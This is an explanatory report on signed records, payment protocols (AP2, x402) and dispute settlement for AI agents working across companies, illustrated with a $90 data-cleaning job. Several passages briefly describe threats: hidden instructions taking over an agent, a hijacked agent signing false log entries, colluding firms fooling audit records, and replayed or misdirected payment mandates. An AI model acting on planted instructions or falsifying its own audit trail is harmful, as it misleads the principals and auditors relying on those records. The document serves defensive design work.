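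Sello can't detect the secret copy if it stays within Cedar's own systems, because no outside service receives a call. Services also have to choose to issue receipts, and Figuera concedes that none has a reason to do so today. That may be too pessimistic for paid work, since a signed record would help Cedar collect its $90.

Collusion is harder to detect. Birch and Cedar could invent the cleaning task, sign a complete set of records and share the $90, and every hash and signature would be valid. Alder might catch them if its own server log showed that nobody had downloaded the payment table. If Cedar did download the table and returned it unchanged, Alder would have to test the returned dataset. Transparency logs would stop the two companies from backdating entries, but not from recording false ones at the time. Figuera assumes that at least one service is honest for the same reason.

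### Current proposals for signed records

Pidlisnyi's Agent Passport System (APS), an individual draft of 28 September 2026, divides an action into three signed records. To read the payment table, Cedar's agent first signs a record of the intended action. The gateway in front of Alder's file server then signs its decision to permit, refuse or narrow the request. After the call, the gateway signs the result as succeeded, failed or unknown. The decision and the result each contain the hash of the previous record. Because the decision and the result are separate, the records can show that an action went ahead after a refusal.

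In May, Figuera noted that in APS the acting agent signed the record of its own action, and said this was a deliberate choice that addresses a different threat from the one Sello addresses. In the September draft, the gateway signs the result, but the draft does not require the gateway and the agent to be different parties, so Alder has to specify in advance whose signature it will accept.

The three kinds of record work in the released TypeScript and Python packages. But 49 of the draft's 99 numbered requirements are in neither package, and neither stops an agent from using one approval twice. The draft defines no way to carry the records over A2A. Pidlisnyi wrote both programs that run the shared tests and says they are not independent implementations.

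In the Delegation Receipt Protocol, an agent may start only after the user has signed a receipt and a log has confirmed it. The receipt contains the permitted actions, the prohibitions, the time limits and a hash of the operator's instructions to the agent. If Alder signed a receipt and Birch then rewrote its agent's instructions, the hashes would differ and the agent's next action would fail the check. Nelson also requires a log entry for every refused action, because unusual refusals can be an early sign that someone has planted instructions in the agent's input. However, the agent signs the log of its own actions, so anyone who has taken over the agent can sign false entries.

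This is also an individual draft, which expires on 15 December 2026. Nelson, who works for the company that offers a hosted version, reports an alpha prototype that passes 1,305 tests. The check that the operator hasn't swapped the model still uses a software stand-in for the secure hardware. Alder, Birch and Cedar would need support for several operators that trust one another's keys, but that support is only planned.

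#### Microsoft's design for rules and evidence

Microsoft's design is the closest fit for two companies, since neither has to share a database or give up control of its rules. A call proceeds only if both companies' policies allow it. For example, Birch might forbid its agent to send data outside the EU, while Cedar accepts data only for cleaning. Birch attaches a signed statement of its limits, and Cedar checks the request against both sets of rules. If the request breaks either set, Cedar returns a general reason and a reference number that both companies can log. Their staff can then discuss the refusal without showing each other the rules.

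A stricter rule takes effect at the next call because the company raises its minimum policy version, which forces any agent with an older copy to fetch the new one. A looser rule can wait until the agent's copy expires, by default after five minutes, because a delay in allowing something does less harm than a delay in forbidding it. Trust doesn't pass along the chain automatically, so Cedar gains none from Alder's arrangement with Birch. Alder and Cedar would both have to agree to an exception, which could cover two steps at most.

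For each call, Birch signs a record of what data it sent, where and why, and Cedar signs a separate record of what data it received and what it did with them. An auditor follows the hashes from one record to the other and asks each company for its own file. In its proposal of 24 April 2026, Microsoft listed the implementation and the software library for these records as future work.

| Proposal | Who signs | Main record | Status and tests |
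|---|---|---|---|
| APS | The agent, then the gateway | Intent, decision and result of one action | Individual draft; partly implemented and tested by its author |
| Delegation Receipt Protocol | The user, then the agent | Authority before the work, then each action | Individual draft; alpha prototype |
| Microsoft | Each company, for its own side | Both sides of one call | Proposed vendor design; implementation still to come |
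| Sello | The service that receives the call | What the service observed | Preprint; speed tests of the cryptography |

None of the four defines a record of whether a customer accepts or rejects delivered work. They record authority and calls, so Birch and Cedar would have to agree on their own format for the decision at 12:25. There is also little sign that separate companies have tried any of the four on real jobs.

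Several narrower proposals could supply parts. Schrock's *EP Authorization Receipts* has a named person sign one exact action, which would suit Birch if it wanted an employee to approve the acceptance. Farley's *Acta Signed Receipts* covers decisions to grant or refuse access. The preprint *Proof of Execution* (2026) proposes issuing a certificate only if the authorisation, its enforcement, the effect and the history pass a joint check.

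### Keeping evidence without revealing everything

The most useful record for an investigator would contain the payment table, the prices and Cedar's cleaning rules. Alder's suppliers wouldn't want their bank details in it, and Cedar wouldn't want its rules in it because Birch could copy them.

Microsoft's partial solution is for each company to keep its own full records and publish at most a hash, a time and the signer's identity. Similarly, an APS decision contains hashes of the policy and other data it was based on. As Pidlisnyi notes, nobody can recompute such a hash without the data, so a company can still block the check by withholding the data.

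A hash can also reveal a short entry. If a record replaces a whole-dollar price between $0 and $120 with its hash, Alder can hash all 121 possible prices and see which one matches. Cedar should therefore add a long random number, called a salt, to each entry before hashing it.

Salted hashes also allow selective disclosure. Suppose Cedar's delivery statement has eight entries. Cedar hashes each with its own salt, combines the hashes in a Merkle tree and signs the root hash. To show Alder only the version of the payment table, Cedar reveals that entry, its salt and three hashes from the tree. Alder recomputes the root hash and checks the signature without seeing the other seven entries. Because Cedar chooses what to reveal, the companies should agree beforehand which entries an auditor may demand.

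Encryption hides the contents of a Sello receipt, but its header still shows which key signed it and contains a hash of the access token. A competitor who reads the log could count Cedar's receipts and see which ones belong to the same token.

Companies must also decide how long to keep the evidence. Cedar can delete its copy of Alder's data soon after Birch accepts the dataset, because its signed hash lets others prove which file it sent. Somebody still has to keep the file until the complaint period ends so that the tests can be repeated. Alder is the natural choice because it owns the data. Under Pidlisnyi's rules, a check counts as failed if nobody can find the file it needs, even if the file's owner deleted it on schedule. The signed statements contain little personal data, so the companies can keep them for as long as either might bring a claim.

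The law may set a minimum standard for these records. Microsoft designed its records partly for Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which covers record-keeping for high-risk AI systems. Microsoft expected the article to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Alder's supplier report may not count as high-risk.

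Entries in an append-only log can't be deleted, so no company should publish personal data in one, even encrypted, without a plan for managing the decryption key. If the owner of a Sello receipt loses the key, the receipt becomes unreadable. The owner can also make it unreadable deliberately by destroying the key when the retention period ends, provided that nobody has kept a copy.

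## Paying for work and issuing receipts

At 12:25, Birch signed its acceptance of the cleaned dataset, but Cedar still hasn't received its $90. When Birch pays, somebody will issue a receipt, and people use that word for any of four facts:

| Fact | Who can vouch for it | In the example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch authorised the payment | Birch | Birch approves $90 for Cedar | The bank may decline it |
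| The payment went through | Cedar or a payment provider | Cedar gets $90 at 12:31 | Cedar may not have done the work |
| Cedar delivered the work | Cedar, with Birch's acknowledgement | The file arrives by 12:11 | The file may be faulty |
| Birch accepted the work | Birch | Birch signs its decision at 12:25 | Birch may never pay |

A payment receipt should show only that the payee or a payment provider accepted or refused a particular payment. The delivery record already covers delivery and acceptance of the work. If Birch pays a deposit and Cedar files the receipt as proof that Birch accepted the work, Cedar may later argue that Birch has lost its right to complain.

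### AP2: proving that somebody approved the purchase

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It lets a seller check that a person authorised an agent's purchase, while a card network or another payment system moves the money. AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has been published but not adopted as a standard. Working groups at the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, are continuing the work.

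The specification divides a purchase among five roles, and one company may play several of them:

| Role | Job | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Chooses what to buy and carries out the purchase | Birch's agent |
| Merchant | Sets the price and fulfils the order | Cedar |
| Credential provider | Holds the buyer's payment details and releases a token for one purchase | Birch's bank or digital wallet |
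| Merchant payment processor | Takes the payment for the merchant | Cedar's payment provider |
| Trusted surface | Shows a person what they are approving and obtains their consent | An approval screen at Birch |

AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent hidden instructions from taking over an agent, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker. A language model may not run the trusted surface, and ordinary code has to perform every check.

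A mandate is a signed authorisation. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the payment network and the processor. If an employee is at the screen when the price is final, they can approve both directly. Otherwise, they approve open mandates, which set limits, and the agent later signs closed mandates for the exact purchase. Cedar's job would work like this:

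1. In the morning, Birch's agent drafts two open mandates. One allows it to buy data cleaning from Cedar, and the other allows it to pay Cedar up to $120. Both contain the agent's public key.
2. The trusted surface shows them to an employee at Birch, who approves them. It then signs both.
3. At 12:28, Cedar signs a checkout, which is a statement of what it is selling and for how much, in this case $90. This can also serve as Cedar's promise to the budget ledger that $90 is its final charge.
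4. Birch's agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for that purchase.
5. The credential provider checks that the $90 payment meets the limits in the open mandate, and releases a payment token.
6. Birch's agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to Cedar, which compares them with its own checkout.
7. Cedar's processor checks that the token is for this checkout and takes the payment.
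8. The processor signs a payment receipt, and Cedar signs a checkout receipt.

If Cedar or the credential provider can't tell whether the purchase meets a limit, it can return an error that brings the employee back to approve the purchase in person.

Both closed mandates contain the hash of Cedar's signed checkout, which ties the payment to the purchase. If somebody changes the price to $95 or substitutes another order, the hashes no longer match. The credential provider can approve the payment without seeing what Birch bought. To prevent anyone from guessing the order from its hash, either Cedar's signature, which the hash also covers, must contain a random element or the checkout must contain a salt.

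The $120 limit caps the payment but doesn't set the money aside, so Birch still needs the reservation in its ledger. Developers also have to check the unit of each amount. AP2 writes a payment amount in cents, so $90 is 9000, but its example of an overall budget is 1000.00, which looks like dollars. One example of an amount range contains 100.50, although the field should contain whole cents. If Birch wrote the cap as 12000 and the other side read it as dollars, the limit would be $12,000.

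The checkout receipt shows whether Cedar accepted the order and may contain an order number. The payment receipt shows whether the payment succeeded, but neither receipt shows that Cedar did the work.

#### Passing a mandate to another agent

AP2 describes passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another as conceptually possible but outside the scope of version 0.2. This is a serious gap for work that crosses several companies, because an open mandate contains one agent's key and only that agent can close it.

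The gap causes no problem in the steps above, because Birch's own agent makes the purchase. But suppose Alder signs an open mandate that lets Birch's agent spend $400, and Cedar's agent needs to buy a $20 address list with some of that money. Birch's agent has no standard way to pass $20 of the mandate to Cedar's agent, so either Birch's agent buys the list itself or Cedar pays and adds $20 to its bill. If Cedar pays, the seller has proof that Cedar authorised the purchase but no evidence that Alder did. The delegation chain would have to supply that evidence separately.

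### x402: paying for a single web request

x402 is an open protocol that lets a program pay as part of an ordinary web request. It uses code 402, "Payment Required", from HTTP, the protocol behind the web. Suppose Cedar also sells address lookups for one cent each. Version 2 of x402 works as follows:

1. Birch's agent asks Cedar's server for an address.
2. The server replies that it requires payment. The reply gives the price, the currency, Cedar's account and a time limit.
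3. Birch's agent signs an authorisation for exactly that transfer. It contains both accounts, the amount, a start and end time, and a nonce, a random number used only once. The agent sends its request again with the authorisation attached.
4. The server checks the authorisation itself or passes it to a facilitator, a service that checks the signature, the balance and the terms. One of them then submits the transfer to a blockchain, a shared public ledger.
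5. The server returns the address together with a settlement response, which shows whether the transfer succeeded and gives the payer's account and a transaction number.

The payment is usually in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. Under the x402 specification, the paying software handles budgets, so Birch's ledger has to approve the one-cent payment before the agent signs it.

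Cedar can also switch on an extension described in x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts*. Cedar's server then signs an offer when it requests payment, which commits Cedar to the price for five minutes by default. After a successful response, the server signs a receipt that records the web address of the request, the payer's account, the blockchain and the time.

x402's documentation describes this receipt as proof of delivery, but it is only Cedar's own statement. A server that returned an empty file with a success code would sign the same receipt. The receipt doesn't contain the amount, and it omits the transaction number unless Cedar chooses to include it. The supplied software compares the receipt's web address and blockchain with the offer. It also checks that the payer's account is one of Birch's own and that the receipt is less than an hour old. A receipt for an earlier lookup at the same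 address could therefore pass.

The word "receipt" has another meaning within x402. Ampersend's software for using x402 over A2A has a "receipts" field in each task, which contains settlement responses. These are about the payment, while the other kind of x402 receipt is about delivery. A settlement response is also weaker evidence than a signed payment receipt. According to an individual draft at the IETF, an auditor can't validate a settlement response later without contacting the facilitator. The auditor could look up the transaction number on the blockchain, but would see only the transfer, not what Birch bought.

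### Compared with an ordinary invoice

With an ordinary invoice, Cedar bills Birch, somebody at Birch checks the bill against the order, and Birch pays by bank transfer, often weeks later. The main cost is staff time. Suppose, for illustration, that an invoice takes $5 of staff time across the two companies, and a card payment costs 3% plus 30 cents. For Cedar's $90 charge, the invoice would cost 5.6% of the price and the card fee would be $3, or 3.3%. For a one-cent lookup, the invoice would cost 500 times the price and the card fee 30 times.

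Companies can reduce the cost by billing small sales together. One monthly invoice for 3,000 lookups would spread the $5 over $30 of sales, so the cost would be a sixth of a cent per lookup. But Cedar would then have to trust Birch to pay for a month of work already done, which it may not want to do for an unknown customer.

| | Invoice and bank transfer | AP2 with a card | x402 with a stablecoin |
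|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Staff time | Card and processor fees | Blockchain and facilitator fees, and any currency conversion |
| Finality | Usually final once the bank completes the transfer, but that may be weeks after the work | Uncertain until the period for card disputes ends | Final once the blockchain confirms the transfer, usually within minutes |
| Reversibility | Birch can withhold payment; afterwards it has to ask Cedar for a refund | Cedar can refund the payment, or the card issuer can reverse it | Cedar has to send the money back in a new payment |
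| One-cent payments | Only when combined | Impractical | Suitable |

The columns can overlap. AP2 can work with several kinds of payment, and one of its code samples uses x402. InfoQ (2026) reports that version 2 of x402 is compatible with bank transfers and card networks. However, the x402 specification gives detailed transfer rules only for blockchains, while for bank networks it suggests how to write their names.

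An irreversible payment is safer for the seller and riskier for the buyer. Blackburn and colleagues list irreversible payment methods, new payees and higher payment values among the reasons to require a person's approval. If Birch pays by stablecoin, it should therefore test the dataset before paying, as it does here.

For one $90 job with clear acceptance tests, an invoice is enough if Cedar is willing to wait for its money. x402 makes more sense for the one-cent lookups. AP2 is most useful when Cedar doesn't know Birch well and wants proof that a person at Birch approved the purchase.

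### Birch's $90 payment to Cedar

Suppose Birch uses AP2 and pays with a company card. The complete record of the payment is spread over three documents:

| Information | Value | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Success | Payment receipt |
| Issuer and time | Cedar's payment processor, 12:31 | Payment receipt |
| Payment identifier | A number for this payment only | Payment receipt |
| Amount and payee | $90.00, Cedar | Closed payment mandate |
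| Source of the money | Birch's company card | Closed payment mandate |
| Work paid for | Shared job number, and hashes of Cedar's delivery statement and Birch's acceptance | Cedar's signed checkout |

The receipt contains the hash of the payment mandate, which contains the hash of the checkout. The amount isn't in the receipt, so Birch has to keep all three documents. AP2 lets the merchant decide what a checkout contains, so Cedar can include the job number and the hashes of the delivery record. Both companies have to agree on the format. An accountant can then trace the $90 from the receipt back to the dataset.

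#### A lost reply

At 12:31, the payment goes through, but the connection drops before the receipt reaches Birch. Birch cannot distinguish this from a request that never arrived. If Birch's software pays again, Cedar receives $180, and Birch's total spending on the job rises from $240 to $330.

A unique payment identifier prevents the second charge. It works like the idempotency key in the budget ledger:

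1. Before it sends anything, Birch's software creates the identifier and saves it with the exact payment request.
2. The payment provider records the identifier and charges $90. The reply gets lost.
3. Birch's software sends the same request with the same identifier.
4. The provider recognises the identifier and returns the original receipt without charging the card again.

As with a reservation, the provider has to check and record the identifier in one indivisible operation. It should also reject a known identifier if the amount or payee has changed.

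Providers keep identifiers for a limited time. Stripe keeps them for 24 hours, according to Eco, a payments company. If Birch's server is down for a weekend, the provider may treat the retry as a new payment, so Birch should ask the provider what happened to the original payment before retrying.

The paying side has to create the identifier, because Birch receives the one in AP2's payment receipt only with the reply. Ordinary software should generate it, since a language model asked to "try again" might start a new payment with a new identifier. As a second safeguard, a provider could use the hash of Cedar's checkout, which Birch knows before paying, to reject further payments for that checkout once one has succeeded.

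#### The same failure with x402

x402 relies largely on the nonce to prevent double payment. The token's software on the blockchain rejects a nonce that has already been used, so Birch can safely resend the same signed authorisation. But if Birch's software signs a new authorisation instead, Birch could pay twice, because the new one has a different nonce and is equally valid. Ambient's *Restart-safe x402 subscriptions in TypeScript*, a guide for one vendor's customers, therefore tells developers to save the exact authorisation before sending it and not to use general-purpose retry software for payments.

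The authorisation also has an end time. In the x402 specification's example, it is valid for 65 seconds. If the blockchain shows no transfer after that, Birch can safely sign another authorisation, because nobody can use the first one any more. A card payment with an unknown outcome doesn't have as clear an end time.

The nonce prevents Birch from being charged twice for the same authorisation, but doesn't guarantee that Birch gets what it paid for. Cedar's server might reject the repeated authorisation as already used and refuse to return the address. An optional x402 extension adds a payment identifier that lets the server recognise a retry and avoid processing the payment again. Birch should check that Cedar supports it.

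### Replay and misdirected mandates in AP2

An agent or a thief can also reuse a genuine mandate. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from eBay, examines two such failures. In a replay, somebody presents the same mandate again while it is still valid. In a context-binding failure, somebody uses a mandate for a task or seller it was not meant for. Neither requires a forged signature. Software that retries too often can cause a replay by accident, and a mandate can leak through debugging logs.

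Their fix is a checking service between the agents and the sellers. It computes a hash of the task, the agent, the seller and the permitted action, and compares it with a hash in the mandate. It also accepts each mandate's nonce only once. The service rejects any mandate older than 60 seconds, so it can delete nonces after that time and keep its memory use small.

In simulated attacks, the service stopped every attack and blocked no legitimate requests. A version that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none. Enforcing single use alone stopped replays but not misdirected mandates, while checking context alone did the reverse. Each check took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second.

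The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because Lan and colleagues built the weaker version without the two checks needed to stop the attacks. The speed test used a mock seller and no real payments. Lan and colleagues say the repair needs no change to AP2's mandate format, but it relies on a context hash inside the mandate.

If Birch retried after the lost reply, their service would prevent a second charge but reject the retry as a replay, so Birch still wouldn't get its receipt. A better service would recognise an exact repeat from the same agent and return the stored receipt.

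The study cites AP2's 2025 announcement, and version 0.2 of AP2 deals with part of the problem. Its payment mandate must name the payee and contain the hash of the checkout, which makes the mandate much harder to redirect. Protection against reuse still depends heavily on the buyer's agent software, which must not sign a second purchase under the same open mandate until it has received a signed rejection of the first. AP2 allows credential providers, networks and processors to reject overlapping mandates but doesn't require them to. If Birch's software is faulty or compromised, Cedar's processor might accept both purchases.

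None of these checks helps if a hidden instruction persuades Birch's agent to buy the wrong thing within its limits.

### How widely companies use these protocols

Lists of partners are weak evidence of use. API Evangelist reports that the x402 Foundation, which now maintains the protocol, began operating on 14 July 2026 with roughly forty member organisations. This shows that companies are interested, but a member may never have made or received an x402 payment. AP2's own code samples imitate payment providers and move no money, so they demonstrate the format but not demand for it.

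Transaction counts would be better evidence, but they can also mislead. Anyone can count transfers on a public blockchain, but a developer's repeated test payments to a server look much like a busy customer's purchases. The useful figures would be the number and value of payments between unrelated companies, and how many of those payments failed or were refunded.

Two companies' software may not work together even if both support the same protocol. x402 changed the names of its HTTP headers in version 2, so software built for version 1 in 2025 looks for payment data under the old names. MPP is also based on code 402 and returns a receipt with each successful response, but it is a separate system. Cedar and Birch should agree on the protocol, the version and the optional extensions, then test one small payment and one deliberate retry before they use it for the $90.

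## Settling disputes

Companies can fall out even when every signature is valid and the money has arrived. Each kind of disagreement calls for different records:

| What the companies dispute | Records that help decide it | What those records can't decide |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had no authority | Identity credential, delegation chain, revocation data and its date | Whether a thief was using the key, or whether the other side had good reason to believe the agent |
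| The agent exceeded its authority | Limits in the delegation record, the request itself, the budget ledger | What a vague limit meant, or whether the principal approved of the act afterwards |
| The result was late or defective | Agreed request and criteria, delivery statement, acknowledgement, test results | Whether the work was good in ways that nobody tested |
| A payment is missing or doubled | Payment receipt, payment identifier, bank or blockchain entry | Whether the payee had earned the money |
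| A subcontractor caused the loss | Both delivery records, and the hashes that link the report to the dataset | How the companies should share the loss |

Payment disputes are usually the easiest to settle, because a bank or processor outside both companies has its own record. If Cedar claims it never got its $90, Birch can produce the processor's receipt from 12:31.

Disputes about authority are harder to settle. Suppose Birch withdraws Cedar's grant at 11:00, and Cedar keeps working until 11:04 because its copy of the revocation list is still within the staleness bound. The records establish both times, but neither company broke a rule, so their contract has to specify who pays for those four minutes of work. Birch is the better choice because it agreed to the bound and chose when to withdraw the grant.

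### A complaint about the $90 dataset

Suppose Alder receives the supplier report at 15:00. The report rates a packaging firm as likely to fail because Alder's payments to the firm seem to have halved. The next morning, a manager at Alder tells Birch that this is wrong, because Alder pays the firm in equal instalments, often two on the same day. Birch follows the hashes from the report back to Cedar's dataset and finds that 100 of the 400 rows Cedar removed as duplicates were separate payments. Each had the same supplier, date and amount as another row, but its own payment number.

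The file passed all four agreed tests, so on the tests alone, Cedar delivered what it promised. But the test for missing rows only compared the delivered and removed rows with the original table, so it couldn't detect a row that Cedar had listed as removed but should have kept. Birch's better argument is its original request, in which it asked Cedar to remove duplicates and keep every payment. Cedar's delivery statement includes the hash of that request.

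The delivery record helps both sides. Cedar signed the list of removed rows, so it can't deny deleting the 100 payments. But Birch had the same list when it signed "accepted" at 12:25, so Cedar can reply that Birch should have checked it. The payment receipt doesn't help either side, because nobody disputes the payment.

The two companies had agreed that Birch would have three working days from delivery to object to faults that the tests couldn't detect, even after acceptance. Birch objects at 11:00 the next day, within the limit. Its signed objection contains the job number, the dataset's hash and the 100 payment numbers. Birch's agent sends the objection as a new A2A task.

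A refund in proportion to the missing rows would be 45 cents (100/20,000 of $90), which ignores the harm their absence caused. A full refund would be too generous, since Birch can restore the rows from Cedar's list within minutes. Both companies have a reasonable case, so they agree that Cedar will refund $30 and keep $60. The refund record should include the original payment identifier, and both companies should sign a note stating that the refund closes the complaint.

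Alder takes no part in this settlement. Its contract is with Birch, which has to correct the report and can't send Alder to Cedar for compensation. Birch was spending Alder's budget, so the $30 goes back to Alder. The budget closed at 15:00 the day before, so Birch can't spend the refund on more work.

The dispute would be much worse if Alder had already cancelled a $10,000 order because of the rating. If Cedar's contract limited its liability to the price of the job, Birch could recover at most $90 from Cedar, while Alder might claim the whole loss from Birch. Birch should therefore limit its liability to Alder too, or insure the difference.

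### AP2's checks at the time of a dispute

Birch paid Cedar under signed AP2 mandates. Before anyone uses them as evidence, AP2 requires five checks:

1. Verify the checkout mandate under the merchant's rules, including any limits in the open mandate.
2. Compute the hash of Cedar's signed checkout again from the checkout itself.
3. Confirm that the checkout receipt refers to the hash of the closed checkout mandate.
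4. Verify the payment mandate under the payment processor's rules, using the checkout hash from the checkout mandate.
5. Confirm that the payment receipt refers to the hash of the closed payment mandate.

If all five succeed, the mandates can serve as evidence of what the user and each of the other parties saw. In the $90 dispute, all five would succeed but wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because nobody denies the order or the price. They would matter if Cedar had charged $95, or if Birch denied approving the purchase.

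Version 0.2 leaves others to decide how to resolve a dispute, how long to keep the documents and how to retrieve them. It lists only the shopping agent and the merchant as possible sources of the checkout mandate and its receipt. If Birch's agent lost its copies, Birch would have to ask Cedar, its opponent, for the evidence. The payment documents are safer because the credential provider, the card network and the processor may hold copies too. The specification suggests that somebody could later automate retrieval using the transaction number in the payment mandate. Until then, the contract should require both companies to keep all the documents for as long as a card dispute or legal claim is possible.

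Card companies are working on part of this problem. EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for card payments, has drafted a framework for "Intent Services" that would let the parties to a payment look up what the customer authorised, even after the sale. Public comments closed on 30 September 2026. The framework may lead to a specification, but no such service is ready to use.

### The Legal Context Protocol

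AP2's mandates don't contain the legal terms of a deal. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) and the technology company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol (LCP) on 24 June 2026 to make those terms easy to find and prove.

*The Standard*, the Legal Context Protocol's core text, requires a company to publish one small file at a fixed address on its web domain. The file has a single compulsory entry, the address of a downloadable document containing the company's terms. Further entries are optional and add up to four levels of trust. If Cedar adopted the protocol, they would work like this:

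| Level | What Cedar publishes | What Birch's agent does | What Birch can show later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The address of its terms | Reads the terms and goes ahead | Its own saved copy |
| 2 | A hash of the terms | Checks the hash before paying | Which text was on offer |
| 3 | A notice that it requires explicit acceptance | Signs the hash, the details of the deal and the time | That Birch's key accepted that text |
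| 4 | The dispute method, jurisdiction, legal contact and returns address | Checks these against Birch's policy before signing | Where and how the two agreed to settle disputes |

At level 4, Cedar can also publish a hash of the dispute clause itself, so that neither company can later produce a different version.

Appendix A of the Legal Context Protocol uses a fictional buyer to illustrate the levels. The buyer's policy lets its agent sign alone only for commitments below $10,000, so a person has to read and approve a $25,000 contract. The policy also lists the arbitration rules the buyer will accept, and the agent checks the seller's chosen rules against that list before signing.

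The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* states that LCP doesn't slow or block a deal. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) says the protocol halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off, but in the appendix the buyer's own policy software stops the purchase.

The same introduction describes binding a hash of the terms to each payment, so that the parties can later prove what the terms were. But a company can comply with the core text by publishing one address and no hash. The file alone guarantees very little, so Birch should check which level Cedar offers. Software may also reuse a saved copy of the file for up to 24 hours, so Birch's agent could miss a change in the terms unless it checks the hash again when it buys.

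The AAA concedes that the protocol makes an agreement provable but not enforceable. The AAA also has an interest in the outcome, since it earns fees from arbitration and the appendix uses its rules as the example.

There is little sign that anyone uses LCP yet. The launch release, the American Arbitration Association's *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026), names Google, IBM and Circle among the founding contributors but reports no purchases or disputes under the protocol. In the $90 case, LCP could have proved that Birch had three working days to object, but it wouldn't have defined what counts as a duplicate.

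### Comparing ways to settle

The times and costs below are rough, and vary with the country and the contract:

| Method | Speed | Cost | Can anyone reverse the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Minutes to days | Staff time | Yes, by a new agreement |
| Card chargeback | Often a quick first refund, then weeks or months if the seller contests it | Low for the buyer; a fee and perhaps the sale for the seller | Yes, if the seller's evidence persuades the card issuer |
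| Escrow | Immediate if the condition for release is clear | The holder's fee, and a delay for the seller | Easily before release, with difficulty afterwards |
| Arbitration | Weeks to months, sometimes longer | Filing and arbitrators' fees, often well above $90 | Rarely, because courts overturn awards only on narrow grounds |
| Courts | Months to years, though small-claims courts are quicker | Court fees, and often lawyers | Yes, on appeal |

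Because Birch paid by card, it could ask its card issuer to reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback. Mekkaoui explains in *Chargebacks* that the issuer has already refunded the customer by the time the seller hears of a fraud claim. In the US, the seller can overturn the claim by producing records of earlier undisputed purchases that share details such as the device or internet address. This evidence may be weaker for agents, since many customers' agents can run on the same cloud servers. In Europe, liability for fraud generally passes to the issuer once the customer has authenticated the payment, so the remaining disputes mostly involve customers who did make the purchase.

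The issuer may also know too little to judge an agent's purchase. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised. Birch's complaint is about quality rather than fraud, and Cedar would respond by presenting Birch's signed acceptance.

In escrow, a third party holds the money until the work meets an agreed condition. If the holder had kept the $90 until the deadline for objections, Birch wouldn't have needed a refund, but Cedar would have waited three working days to be sure of its money. If software had released the money as soon as the four tests passed, Cedar would have received it at 12:25 and Birch would have been no better off.

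The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* recommends escrow for high-value commitments. For large numbers of small purchases, it suggests checking the delivery before or around the time of payment, because a dispute would cost more than the purchase. If one of Cedar's one-cent address lookups fails, Birch's only sensible remedy is to ask for another lookup or change supplier.

Arbitration requires both parties' consent. The American Arbitration Association has tried to speed it up with an online service in which AI drafts the award and a human arbitrator reviews it (*Digital Dispute Resolution Center™* terms, 2025). Even so, paying for a ruling on $30 would make little sense. For a large loss between companies in different countries, arbitration has an advantage over going to court because awards are generally easier to enforce abroad than court judgments.

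A chain of contracts can also produce inconsistent rulings. Alder never signed Birch's agreement with Cedar, so an arbitrator might find the dataset good enough while a court finds the report defective. Birch would then pay Alder and recover nothing from Cedar. Birch can reduce this risk by using the same definitions and forum in both contracts, and by allowing itself enough time to object to Cedar's work after Alder complains.

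### Who answers for an agent's acts

An AI agent can't owe money or appear in court, so a contract it makes can bind only a person or a company. In the US, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, recognises contracts between electronic agents even if no person reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act gives legal effect to electronic signatures, and the EU's eIDAS regulation forbids courts from rejecting a signature merely because it is electronic. The United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL, produced a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, but a model law has no force until a country enacts it.

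The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E*, which isn't legal advice, applies the older concepts of actual authority, apparent authority and ratification to whether a particular agent could bind a particular company. Suppose Birch's agent orders $150 of data cleaning from Cedar, although Birch allowed only $120. The agent had no actual authority for that order. Cedar might still claim apparent authority if Birch's conduct, such as paying several earlier $150 bills, gave Cedar good reason to trust the order. The claim would be weak if Cedar had read the $120 limit in the delegation record. Birch could also ratify the order by using the dataset after learning the price.

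The delegation record could cause trouble for Alder too. It names Alder as the principal so that Cedar can check whose authority it relies on. In contract law, a principal is someone an agent can commit to a contract, so Cedar might argue that Birch hired it on Alder's behalf. If Alder doesn't want to owe Cedar anything, both contracts should state that Birch hires Cedar in its own name.

The law is least settled where nobody signs the terms. The Legal Context Protocol's page about level 1 treats going ahead with a purchase as consent. Its legal appendix is more cautious, because courts developed the rules on posted terms for human customers and no binding decision settles whether an agent's purchase commits its principal to them. Some businesses already assume it does; according to PYMNTS, Target treats an agent's choices as the customer's own. Consumer-protection law can override terms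 even if a customer has validly accepted them.

Mondaq's *Who Said 'Buy'?*, a lawyers' note, suggests that companies review how their contracts divide responsibility when an agent exceeds its instructions or somebody tampers with it. It also suggests that they secure access to the agent logs they would need as evidence, since an opponent has little reason to hand them over once a dispute begins.

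### Approval without understanding

In an announcement quoted in National Law Review's *From E-Commerce to A-Commerce* (2025), Google promised that AP2's signed mandates would provide "a clear foundation for accountability". The mandates do remove some arguments, because Birch can't plausibly deny that its key approved the $90 and Cedar can't change the price afterwards.

But a signature shows what somebody approved, not whether the agent understood the request. Birch and Cedar have identical copies of every document and still disagree about what a duplicate is. The appendix to the Legal Context Protocol relies on proof of what the seller offered and the buyer accepted, rather than on what an agent understood. This works when the text is clear, but Birch's request could reasonably mean two things.

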